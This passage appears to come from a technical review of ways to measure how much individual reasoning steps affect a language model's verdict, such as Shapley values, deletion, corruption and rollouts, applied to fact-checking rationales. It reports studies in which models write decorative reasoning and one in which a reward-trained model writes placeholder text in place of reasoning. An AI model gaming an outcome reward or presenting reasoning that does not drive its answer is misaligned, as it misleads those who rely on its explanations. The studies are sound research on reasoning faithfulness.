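The opposite problem arises when two steps help only in combination. Take the claim "The Eiffel Tower is older than the Statue of Liberty." One step dates the tower's completion to 1889, and another dates the statue's dedication to 1886. Suppose the probability of "false" is 0.9 with both dates and 0.5 with one or neither. Deleting either step lowers the probability by 0.4, so the steps seem to contribute 0.8 in total, when together they add only 0.4. In log probability, each step has a Δ of 0.588, which is the whole gain from having both.

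A "true" verdict usually requires every check to pass, while a single error is enough for "false". Leave-one-out scoring will therefore tend to overstate the importance of the steps behind a "true" verdict. When a claim has more than one error, it will also tend to understate the importance of the steps behind a "false" verdict, because removing the step that finds one error leaves the others to support the verdict.

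Removing both steps can distinguish the two situations. The calculation starts with the probability with both steps present, subtracts each of the two probabilities with only one step removed, and adds the probability with both removed. The overlapping steps give $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.6 = -0.3$, and the jointly needed steps give $0.9 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4$. The result is zero if the steps' effects add up. The drawback is the number of tests, since a twelve-step rationale has 66 pairs.

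Carton and colleagues looked for both patterns by randomly deleting words from excerpts that people had marked. If an excerpt repeats itself, the remaining words still support the prediction, so sufficiency falls slowly. Comprehensiveness falls quickly, because each deleted word returns to the rest of the text, where it can restore the prediction. If the words support the prediction only in combination, sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness falls slowly. Film reviews and comments containing personal attacks showed the redundant pattern. On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, but in their own table of patterns, irrelevant words make both scores fall slowly, and two fast falls indicate brevity. The FEVER excerpts therefore seem to contain little repetition. A rationale of more than ten model-written steps could well contain more.

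### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it here, start with the claim alone and add the steps one at a time in random order, recording how much each step raises the verdict's probability when it joins. A step's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SalaMAnder*, a study of worked examples in mathematics, write it as

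$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps and $v(S)$ is the value when only the steps in $S$ are present. With two steps there are only two orders:

| | Gain if the step joins first | Gain if it joins second | Shapley value | Fall when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
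| Jointly needed steps | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Shapley values always add up to the total gain, 0.30 in one case and 0.40 in the other. This is one of four rules for fair division that *SPRM* (Bao, Ip et al., 2026) lists, and the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four. The other three are that interchangeable steps get equal credit, that a step which never changes anything gets none, and that the credits for a weighted sum of two games equal the same weighted sum of each game's credits.

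The Shapley value gives interchangeable steps equal credit, so a high value doesn't show that a step is necessary. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this briefly with two identical models, each able to do the whole job alone. Each receives a value of 1/2, although removing either one would cause no loss.

Repetition also dilutes the credit. If five steps all give 1889 as the year, each gets a fifth of the 0.30, or 0.06, and a minor step worth 0.07 ranks above all of them. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) tests this effect on SHAP, a widely used set of methods based on Shapley values, by adding exact copies of the features that malware classifiers use. With one copy per feature, the originals should in theory lose half their credit. They lost 40–50% in one classifier. In another, the losses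 were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others occasionally gaining credit.

So ranking steps by Shapley value would not fix LonsRex's top-three test. Several copies of one strong step could rank below minor remarks, or take all three places and crowd out a check on another part of the claim. A *greedy search* would handle copies better. It first picks the step that best supports the verdict on its own, then repeatedly adds the step that most increases the support from those already chosen. Choosing three steps out of twelve this way takes 33 forward passes. The search would choose either $e_1$ or $f$, and the other would then add no support. However, it could miss the two dates in the Statue of Liberty example, because neither helps until the other is present.

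The Shapley value also can't show which of two overlapping steps the model actually used. Urbaniak and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom a bank rejected because she is a woman, without looking at her credit record. SHAP tends to split responsibility about evenly between her sex and her credit. Similarly, if a model relied on $e_1$ and ignored $f$, both steps would still get 0.15, since the calculation uses only the verdict's probability for each set of steps.

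Philosophers and computer scientists have developed a theory of *actual causality* for such cases, which involves changing a possible cause while keeping some other facts fixed. For Alice, this means comparing her with a man who has also not failed a credit check. He would get the loan. A graded version from 2004, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe, gives a cause a responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If the outcome is a probability of 0.9, $e_1$ has a responsibility of 1/2 because $f$ must be removed first, while each date in the Statue of Liberty example has a responsibility of 1.

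### Shapley values for reasoning steps

An exact calculation needs the verdict's probability for every possible set of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 possible sets, so at ten steps each, the 598,000 correct rationales behind LonsRex would take about 612 million forward passes instead of 7.2 million. Xin and colleagues instead sample a limited number of sets of each size. With ten samples per size, their method needs at most 2,880 evaluations for twelve steps, which is not far below the 4,096 in the full calculation. For thirty steps it needs at most 18,000, compared with more than a billion.

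Xin and colleagues scored the mathematical expressions in worked examples that they gave a model before a new problem. The number of expressions with a positive Shapley value had average correlations with accuracy of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.31 for three models, but individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82. They argue that expressions rarely duplicate each other, but that assumption is less safe for verification steps. Their value function looks wrong as printed. It equals the answer's average log-probability if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are negative, so a wrong answer would score higher than a right one. They also call these numbers "logits", which can be positive, so the error may be only in the notation.

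*llmSHAP* (late 2025) studied Shapley values for the words in a prompt and suggested applying them to reasoning steps in future work. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies Shapley values to the steps inside training examples. To avoid searching all the steps at once, it first finds the most influential examples and then scores only the steps within those.

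Bao and colleagues treat each reasoning step as a player, but steps can't always be reordered. In a mathematical proof, step 5 may make no sense before step 4, so most random orders are impossible. Bao and colleagues show that if only the original order counts, a step's credit is the gain from adding it to the steps before it. In the tower rationale, $e_1$ would get 0.30 and $f$ would get nothing, and putting $f$ first would reverse this. In the Statue of Liberty example, whichever date came second would get the full 0.40. Verification steps are usually easier to reorder than proof steps, since checking a date seldom relies on checking a place. Averaging over orders therefore suits them better.

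To avoid this dependence on order, Bao and colleagues train a small network to predict whether a solution is correct from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step. They then gradually change all the embeddings together from blank to their actual values, adding up how strongly each step affects the prediction along the way. If the prediction changes smoothly between the four probabilities in the tower example, $e_1$ and $f$ again get 0.15 each, and the two dates 0.20 each.

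But a later filter removes the credit for exact duplicates. It keeps a step's credit only if that credit has the same sign as the step's removal score. Bao and colleagues exclude negative interactions, like the −0.3 above, from the removal score to avoid penalising later steps repeatedly for one early mistake. If two steps overlap completely, the removal score is therefore zero, and neither step keeps its credit. Bao and colleagues' experiments cover mathematics and computer code.

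### Removing random subsets

Deleting random sets of steps and fitting a linear equation to the results takes less computation. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to find which sentences in a source text led a model to make a statement. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying in the text. After each random deletion, *ContextCite* uses a forward pass to get the probability of the original statement and converts it to *log-odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they are easier to fit with a linear equation. The equation has one weight per sentence, and these weights are the scores.

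Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Across three datasets of questions and news summaries, the method with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out scoring.

A plain linear model fitted directly to the probabilities in our two examples gives each overlapping step 0.15 and each jointly needed step 0.20, the same as the Shapley value. But it can't describe the overlap. For the tower, it predicts 0.675 with neither step, 0.825 with one and 0.975 with both, while the true values are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

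With more copies, the fit and the Shapley value give different scores. One of five identical steps matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one in sixteen random sets. Its weight is therefore about 0.019, compared with a Shapley value of 0.06. Liu and colleagues treat *ContextCite* as an approximation to leave-one-out scoring, which is reasonable when the steps' effects are additive, but the two methods score overlapping steps differently even with unlimited data.

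Wei and colleagues also fit a linear equation, but to a model's own reasoning, and by default they delete only one unit of text at a time. Unless the fit penalizes large weights, each weight then equals the ordinary leave-one-out difference, so overlapping steps still score zero. A version that takes more compute also deletes random pairs of units, but this improved their test scores on mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge by only about 1% at most, possibly because it samples few of the pairs. For a text with 30 units, it would test 30 of the 435 pairs.

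For a twelve-step rationale, 32 random deletions would take about two and a half times as much computation as leave-one-out scoring. A bigger concern is that deleting half the steps disrupts the text far more than deleting one, so the scores depend more on how the model responds to unusual text.

### Attention and gradients

Some methods use the model's internal values instead of deleting steps. *Attention weights* show how much a network draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. *CRISP* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, ranks steps by the attention they receive from the marker that ends the model's reasoning. *Gradients* measure how quickly the verdict's log-probability changes with tiny changes to the embeddings of a step's words. Neither attention weights nor gradients measure the effect of removing a step.

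Gradients can also fail on overlapping steps. In the smooth version of the tower example, slightly weakening $e_1$ changes almost nothing while $f$ is at full strength, so both gradients are zero. Bao and colleagues avoid this by adding up gradients as the steps fade in, instead of measuring them only at the end.

Attention is inconsistent in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as their own method with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. Wei and colleagues tried blocking attention to a piece of reasoning in one layer, which takes much less computation than deleting the text. On school mathematics, blocking scored 107 for the model where full deletion scored 231.

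### LonsRex's mutual-attribution score

Wang and colleagues deal with repetition differently, by comparing several rationales for the same claim. They assume that an influential kind of check is more likely to be necessary if it appears in many of these rationales. They combine the resulting *mutual-attribution score* with the self-attribution score to choose training data.

Each claim has $K = 3$ rationales, one from each of three generators. A small language model such as BERT turns every step into an embedding. *K-means clustering* then groups the embeddings. It picks a number of centres, assigns each step to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. (The K in K-means is not the number of rationales.) Wang and colleagues call the groups *verification perspectives*, and give examples such as the reliability of the source and consistency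 with common sense.

To measure the contribution of perspective $m$ to rationale $k$, the program deletes all the steps in that group at once (equation 9):

$$\Delta_{mk} = \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_k \mid x, E_k) - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_k \mid x, E_k \setminus \{m\}).$$

This can solve the overlap problem. If $e_1$ and $f$ are in the same group, deleting both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and the perspective gets a Δ of 0.405 instead of zero. It doesn't help when the overlapping steps are in different groups, as they might be for a claim with both a wrong date and a wrong city. A broad group, such as "consistency with common sense", might also cover most of a rationale, in which case a reader could learn little about any particular step from its Δ.

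Wang and colleagues define the importance of a perspective as the *mutual information* between the verdict $Y$ and two facts: whether a rationale includes the perspective, $A_m$, and how much it contributes, $\Delta_m$. Mutual information measures how much some facts reduce our uncertainty about another, and it is never negative. It can be split into two parts (equation 13):

$$I(Y; A_m, \Delta_m) = I(Y; A_m) + I(Y; \Delta_m \mid A_m).$$

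The first part is the average of $\log[P(Y \mid A_m)/P(Y)]$. In equation 14, Wang and colleagues replace it with $P(A_m=1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid A_m=1)]$. This drops the baseline $P(Y)$ and leaves out the rationales that lack the perspective. The second part contains the same expression with a minus sign, so the two cancel, leaving (equation 16)

$$P(A_m=1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid \Delta_m, A_m=1)\big].$$

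The sign problem appears here because a quantity that was never negative is now an average log-probability, which can't be above zero.

The remaining steps turn this into something a program can compute. Wang and colleagues estimate $P(A_m=1)$ as the share of rationales that include the perspective. They replace the unknown probability of the verdict with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which rises from 0 to 1 as Δ increases. If $\mathcal{K}_m$ is the set of rationales with perspective $m$, its importance is (equation 20)

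$$g_m = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_m}\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_{mk}}\big),$$

and a rationale's mutual-attribution score is the sum of $g_m$ over its perspectives (equation 21).

The formula is easy to test with $K = 3$. The last column of this table adds back a baseline of $\log 2$ for each rationale that contains the perspective, which is appropriate if "real" and "fake" are equally likely:

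| Perspective | Found in | Δ | $g_m$ as printed | $g_m$ with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and common | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | −0.474 | 0.219 |
| Useful but rare | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | −0.158 | 0.073 |
| Harmful and rare | 1 of 3 | −0.5 | −0.325 | −0.094 |

The formula as printed puts the useful perspective shared by all three rationales in last place, below one that lowers the verdict's probability. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' assumption that frequent, high-contribution perspectives are more likely to be necessary. Restoring the baseline gives the order they intended. Removing the minus sign instead would not work, because a harmful perspective would then score higher than an equally common useful one.

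The sum in equation 21 makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues say that more high-contribution perspectives should raise the score, but every perspective lowers the total. A rationale with eight useful perspectives, each found in all three rationales, scores −3.79, while a rationale with only two such perspectives scores −0.95. Their final measure is the average of the two attribution scores. The tower's self-attribution score was only 0.074, so differences of this size would largely determine which rationales they kept. If the program follows the printed formula, it mostly selects rationales with few perspectives. That might still reduce over-verification (checking so many details that the model leans towards "fake"), though not for the reason Wang and colleagues give. Without the code, it is impossible to tell whether the program follows the printed formula.

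Even with the sign corrected, the score would be a poor estimate of mutual information. The 598,000 correct rationales cover 316,000 claims, an average of fewer than two per claim. If the program compares only correct rationales, those for a given claim all have the same verdict, so a perspective has no uncertainty to reduce and the true mutual information is zero. The three generators are also closely related, as all are Qwen3 models. A check may appear in all their rationales because Qwen3 models tend to include it, even if the claim doesn't require it.

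## What if a step is corrupted or cut off instead?

Deleting a step leaves a gap in the rationale, and the gap itself may affect the verdict. Researchers can instead corrupt the step, for example by changing "Records give 1889" to "Records give 1899", or cut the rationale off at some point and ask the model for its verdict. The experiments below used mathematics, puzzles and general-knowledge questions, not fact-checking rationales.

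### Asking for the verdict early

In *early-exit answering*, a program keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point, adds a cue such as "The final result is", and records the model's answer or its probability. Doing this after every step shows how the verdict changes. For the Eiffel Tower claim, the probability of "false" might be 0.55 with the claim alone, 0.85 after $e_1$ and 0.90 at the end, so most of the change comes at $e_1$.

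Models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models for an answer after every sentence. Across multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and choices between software tools, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of cases. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after their early answer first matched their final one.

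*Reasoning Theater* (2026), which estimates a model's confidence from its internal activity, gives an example closer to fact-checking. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model is very confident of its answer from the first step, yet writes that it needs to recall the term.

The choice of measure matters more when there are only two possible verdicts. A model that starts by guessing will match its final verdict about half the time, so the first match would often place the decision too early. The last change in verdict is safer, but brief reversals can distort it. Datta and colleagues found about three such reversals per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so they also tried counting only changes that lasted for several sentences.

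The cue may also fail to stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that insert the marker a model normally writes when it finishes thinking. The model sometimes kept reasoning where it should have answered. A program avoids this problem if it reads the verdict's probability straight after the cue, before the model writes anything else.

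### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine early exits with corrupted steps. Their *True-Thinking Score* (TTS) measures how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its answer. Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the step and $C$ the steps before it, with $s'$ and $C'$ for their corrupted versions. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model gives after its full reasoning, whether or not it is correct. The program stops straight after the step and compares two probabilities of $y^*$, one with the original step and one with the corrupted step. It does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted:

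$$\text{ATE}_{\text{nec}} = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s'),$$

$$\text{ATE}_{\text{suf}} = P(y^* \mid q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid q, C', s').$$

ATE stands for *average treatment effect*, the statistical term for the average difference that an intervention makes. The necessity effect, $\text{ATE}_{\text{nec}}$, tests whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound. The sufficiency effect, $\text{ATE}_{\text{suf}}$, tests whether the step can still move the model towards $y^*$ when the earlier steps no longer support it. The score is the average of their sizes, ignoring sign:

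$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{ATE}_{\text{nec}}| + |\text{ATE}_{\text{suf}}|\big).$$

To see how this works, take the longer tower rationale, which ends with $f$, "The tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889." Suppose that corrupting $f$ or $e_1$ means changing 1889 to 1899, the date in the claim. The probabilities of "false" might be:

| Earlier steps | With $f$ intact | With $f$ corrupted | Effect |
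|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score for $f$ is $(0.10 + 0.50)/2$, or 0.30. Deleting $f$ gave a contribution of zero, because $e_1$ also supplies the right date. Corrupting $e_1$ removes the date from that step and shows that $f$ can refute the claim without $e_1$.

$e_1$ has no earlier steps to corrupt, so its two effects are the same. The program also stops before the model reaches $f$, so $f$ can't make up for the corrupted date. If corrupting $e_1$ lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.25, its score is 0.60, twice the score of $f$, although both steps give the same date. Part of this difference comes from their order.

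Stopping early also gives a step no credit for anything it makes possible later, as with the first date in the Statue of Liberty example. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average.

Ignoring the sign means that a step that opposes the verdict counts as much as one that supports it. This suits Zhao and colleagues, who want to know whether the model uses a step at all, but it would not suit LonsRex, which penalises steps with negative contributions.

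Another difficulty is that the program doesn't treat all steps alike. It corrupts a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, but deletes the step if it has no numbers. Corrupting a step can introduce a reason for a different answer, whereas deleting it only removes a reason. A step with a number may therefore score higher than an equally important step without one.

### What the score finds in mathematics

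Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it has little effect on the answer. In their main results, this means a score of 0.005 or less, so the corruption changes the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

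The scores have a long tail. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the mean score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was around 0.03. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same solution.

Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. In one solution, Nemotron3-Nano checked a trigonometric identity it had just derived. Changing the numbers in the check moved the answer's probability by less than one part in a hundred billion.

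To test the cutoff, Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in internal activity between influential steps and steps that scored zero. They added this difference to the model's activity as it read a corrupted step, to see whether the model would start to follow the error. Adding it had almost no effect when the supposedly influential steps scored below 0.03. The 0.005 cutoff therefore seems strict, and the true share of decorative steps could be higher.

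But a low score can also mean that the model could produce the answer without the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that every corruption study should first measure accuracy without any reasoning.

The difficulty of the question also matters. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in solutions that had reached the right answer, cut the text off there, and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then went wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure is probably too high, because human annotators found fewer errors than the automatic labels did. Even within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

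This makes it hard to compare steps between claims. If a model has learned when the Eiffel Tower opened, a wrong date in a step may not change its answer, but the same kind of error about an obscure bridge might. The step about the bridge would then score higher even if the two rationales were equally well written.

### Pruning and retraining

If low-scoring steps are decorative, removing them should do little harm. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems, removed some of them, and asked the model to answer from what remained. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This test is fairly independent of the scores, which come mostly from corrupting numbers rather than deleting steps. However, the paper doesn't mention removing sentences that state the answer. If these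 sentences score highly and are kept, the model can copy the answer from them.

Zhao and colleagues also used pruned solutions as training data. They halved the number of steps in 300 solutions to MATH problems and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on them for five epochs (passes through the data). The table compares the result with two other ways of training a model to reason more briefly:

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
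|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip (drops less important words) | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| Self-training on concise solutions | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Self-training on TTS-pruned solutions | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The pruned solutions shortened the reasoning on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The text gives the cut as 66%, which is probably the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K the cut was 20%. The model kept its accuracy on MATH and gained 11 points on GSM8K, although all the training examples came from MATH.

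### Corrupting a fact-check

Small numerical changes work in mathematics because a wrong number usually leads to a wrong answer. In fact-checking, they can fail on the most important step. Adding or subtracting up to 3 turns the 1889 in $e_1$ into a year between 1886 and 1892. Every year in that range still contradicts the claim's 1899, so the verdict stays "false" and $e_1$ looks decorative.

If the claim correctly gives 1889, the same changes make $e_1$ contradict it, and the step looks decisive. Only one year can confirm a claim about a date, so changing the year in a step that refutes the claim will usually produce another refutation. Numerical corruption will therefore tend to make steps behind "false" verdicts look less important than they are. A fairer test would reverse each step's finding, so that a step that disagreed with the claim now agrees with it, and vice versa.

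Many verification steps contain no relevant number. In the coral reef example, one step by Wang and colleagues' LonsRex-4B confirms that Derek Manzello is a real person who coordinated the Coral Reef Watch Program. The only numbers in that step are the years 2016–2018, and shifting them slightly would not change the finding. A useful corruption would name someone else as coordinator, or deny that Manzello ever held the post.

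Zhao and colleagues have already tried this kind of rewriting on another task, common-sense questions. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reasoning, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where to buy magazines. The scores again had a long tail.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studies reasoning about scenarios in text and images, uses a more detailed procedure. A judge first picks out sentences that seem important to the verdict. The program then deletes one, reverses its main point, or adds a plausible detail that the scenario doesn't support. Two annotators check a sample of the edits. A fact-verification experiment would need similar checks, because a careless rewrite can change two findings at once or make the step absurd.

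The corruption also has to affect something the task depends on. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty, and only 0.8% to whether the corruption was numerical or textual. But on multistep arithmetic, Gemma went wrong in 64.5% of cases after numerical changes and 18.6% after textual ones. On logic and counting tasks, numerical changes did slightly less damage than textual ones, probably because they were irrelevant to the task.

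Answer leakage is a separate problem. Garcia corrupted the last third of the solution to each of 300 school mathematics problems, and Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the original test had mostly measured whether the model could copy the answer.

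Garcia also put a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. Accuracy fell to 2% or less for several models with about seven billion parameters. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. LonsRex prepares its data with scoring models in the size range where Garcia found the strongest effect, so a corruption test on its rationales should first remove lines such as "Verdict: Real".

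### Scoring the reasoning as a whole

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use early exits to score a whole piece of reasoning. Their *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) cuts the text after every token. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens, then

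$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and at most 0.693 with natural logarithms. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given much the same answer wherever the text stopped.

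CIR depends heavily on where the decisive step comes. Suppose the four tower steps are equally long, and the probability of "false" is 0.60 until the end of $e_1$ and 0.90 afterwards. The divergence between those two values is 0.063. If $e_1$ comes first, only a quarter of the cuts fall before its end, so CIR is about 0.016. If $e_1$ comes last, CIR is about 0.063. A rationale therefore gets a higher CIR if its main reason comes at the end, though readers may want it at the start.

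Scores are also lower when there are only two verdicts. A model that starts undecided, at 0.50, and ends up certain can have a CIR of at most 0.216. In a puzzle with thousands of possible answers, the starting probability can be close to zero, so the limit is close to 0.693. Yu and colleagues treat scores below 0.1 or 0.15 as low, but those cutoffs would be too strict for fact-checking.

Their other metric, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR), tests whether the reasoning makes sense without the question. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then uses the remaining reasoning to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

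Yu and colleagues used both metrics to study reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and math problems. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, instead of reasoning.

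Some tasks may not need written reasoning. On tasks where both metrics ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than one trained to reason first. Where at least one metric was high, reasoning first gave an 18-point advantage. On the hardest MATH problems, training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

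Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the scores. One was to fine-tune the model on 512 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with scores near zero, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 with this fine-tuning and about 0.05 without it, while SR was about 0.75 with it and less than 0.1 without it.

The other way was to add a metric to the reward. The abstract calls this a "joint reward", but each experiment added either CIR or SR, not both. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, but its wording became less varied. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero.

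### Adapting SR to two verdicts

The second model isn't given the claim, so with only $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ it lacks the claim's date and should output "no answer found", as instructed. Adding $e_4$, which repeats the claim, lets it compare 1889 with 1899 and answer "false". Whether the rationale passes SR therefore depends on $e_4$, even though that step contributed nothing in the deletion test.

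Yu and colleagues foresaw that models might repeat the question to raise their scores, and designed a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. In the tower example, this would remove $e_4$, and the rationale would fail despite refuting the claim. A better test for fact verification would give the second model each claim twice, once with the rationale and once without, and measure how much more often the model reaches the original verdict when it has the rationale.

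Removing the answer is also harder when it is an ordinary word. In the coral reef rationale, deleting every "real" would damage the statement that Manzello is "a real person" but leave the line "Verdict: Accurate" in place. A program would need to recognise statements of the verdict by their meaning.

With only two possible verdicts, the second model's answers can also agree by chance. If it picks between them at random with equal probability in both conditions, its answers will agree half the time. If it answers "fake" 80% of the time in both conditions, unrelated answers will agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard correction for chance agreement, would then reduce an SR of 0.80 to $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. Yu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by preferring tasks with more than two possible answers.

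## What if the model rewrites the reasoning after a step is removed?

Deleting a step leaves the later steps unchanged, including any that the model wrote because of the deleted one. Researchers can instead cut the rationale just before the step and let the model write a new ending, called a *rollout*. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so researchers collect many rollouts and count how often each verdict comes up.

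Deletion measures how much the verdict depends on a step when the rest of the text is fixed. Rewriting measures how likely the model would have been to reach the same verdict if it had not written that step. The results can differ in either direction.

In the Eiffel Tower rationale that ends with "So the year in the claim is wrong", deleting $e_1$ (records give 1889) might lower the probability of "false" only from 0.90 to 0.88. If the model had never mentioned the date, it would have no basis for that conclusion, and perhaps only 60% of its rollouts would end in "false". Deletion therefore understates the importance of $e_1$ in this example.

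In the original four-step rationale, deleting $e_1$ lowered the probability of "false" from 0.90 to 0.60. But a model that knows the date well will often write it again. Suppose 80% of the rollouts restate 1889 and 90% of those end in "false", while 60% of the remaining rollouts end in "false". Then 84% of all rollouts end in "false", so $e_1$ is almost unnecessary by this measure, even though nothing else in the original rationale refutes the claim.

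Low deletion scores caused by repetition are a problem in practice. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a negative result from trying to find each step's role by changing one step at a time and leaving the others intact. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could still recover the right answer from the other steps.

### PNS for a chain of reasoning

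Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply Pearl's probabilities to rewritten reasoning. They tested their method on mathematics and common-sense questions. Let $q$ be the question, $y$ the correct answer, $A$ the model's answer and $S$ its full reasoning. They define sufficiency for the reasoning as a whole:

$$PS = P(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y, \bar{S}, q).$$

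Here $do(S)$ means that the program inserts the reasoning $S$, and $\bar{S}$ is other reasoning, possibly blank, that led to a wrong answer. PS is the probability that $S$ would have corrected the answer.

They define necessity for a single step $s_t$. The program keeps the earlier steps $s_{<t}$, replaces $s_t$ with an incorrect or corrupted version $\bar{s}_t$, and lets a model write new later steps $s'_{>t}$. Call the altered reasoning $S'$. Then

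$$PN = P(A_{do(S')} \neq y \mid A = y, S, q), \qquad PNS = P(A_S = y,\; A_{S'} \neq y).$$

PNS is the probability that the original reasoning reaches the correct answer $y$ and the altered reasoning does not, so it cannot explain why a model reached a wrong verdict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, mostly measures how often rollouts match the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. That measure would also work for a mistaken fact-check.

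A lemma gives a simple way to calculate PNS when the original reasoning always succeeds:

$$PNS = 1 - P(A = y \mid do(S')).$$

If $S$ always succeeds, either both versions succeed or only $S$ does, so the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 1. The probability that both succeed is the probability that $S'$ succeeds, and the remainder is PNS. So if 40 of 100 rollouts with $S'$ reach the right answer, the step's PNS is about 0.60. This argument doesn't need monotonicity, the assumption that adding a sound step never prevents the right answer.

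The lemma requires the original reasoning $S$ to succeed with certainty, but the program checks this by testing it only once. Suppose $S$ succeeds 90% of the time and $S'$ succeeds 60% of the time. PNS could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, depending on how the successes overlap, and the lemma gives 0.4, the top of the range.

### The pruning algorithm

Yu, Wang and colleagues use PNS to shorten reasoning:

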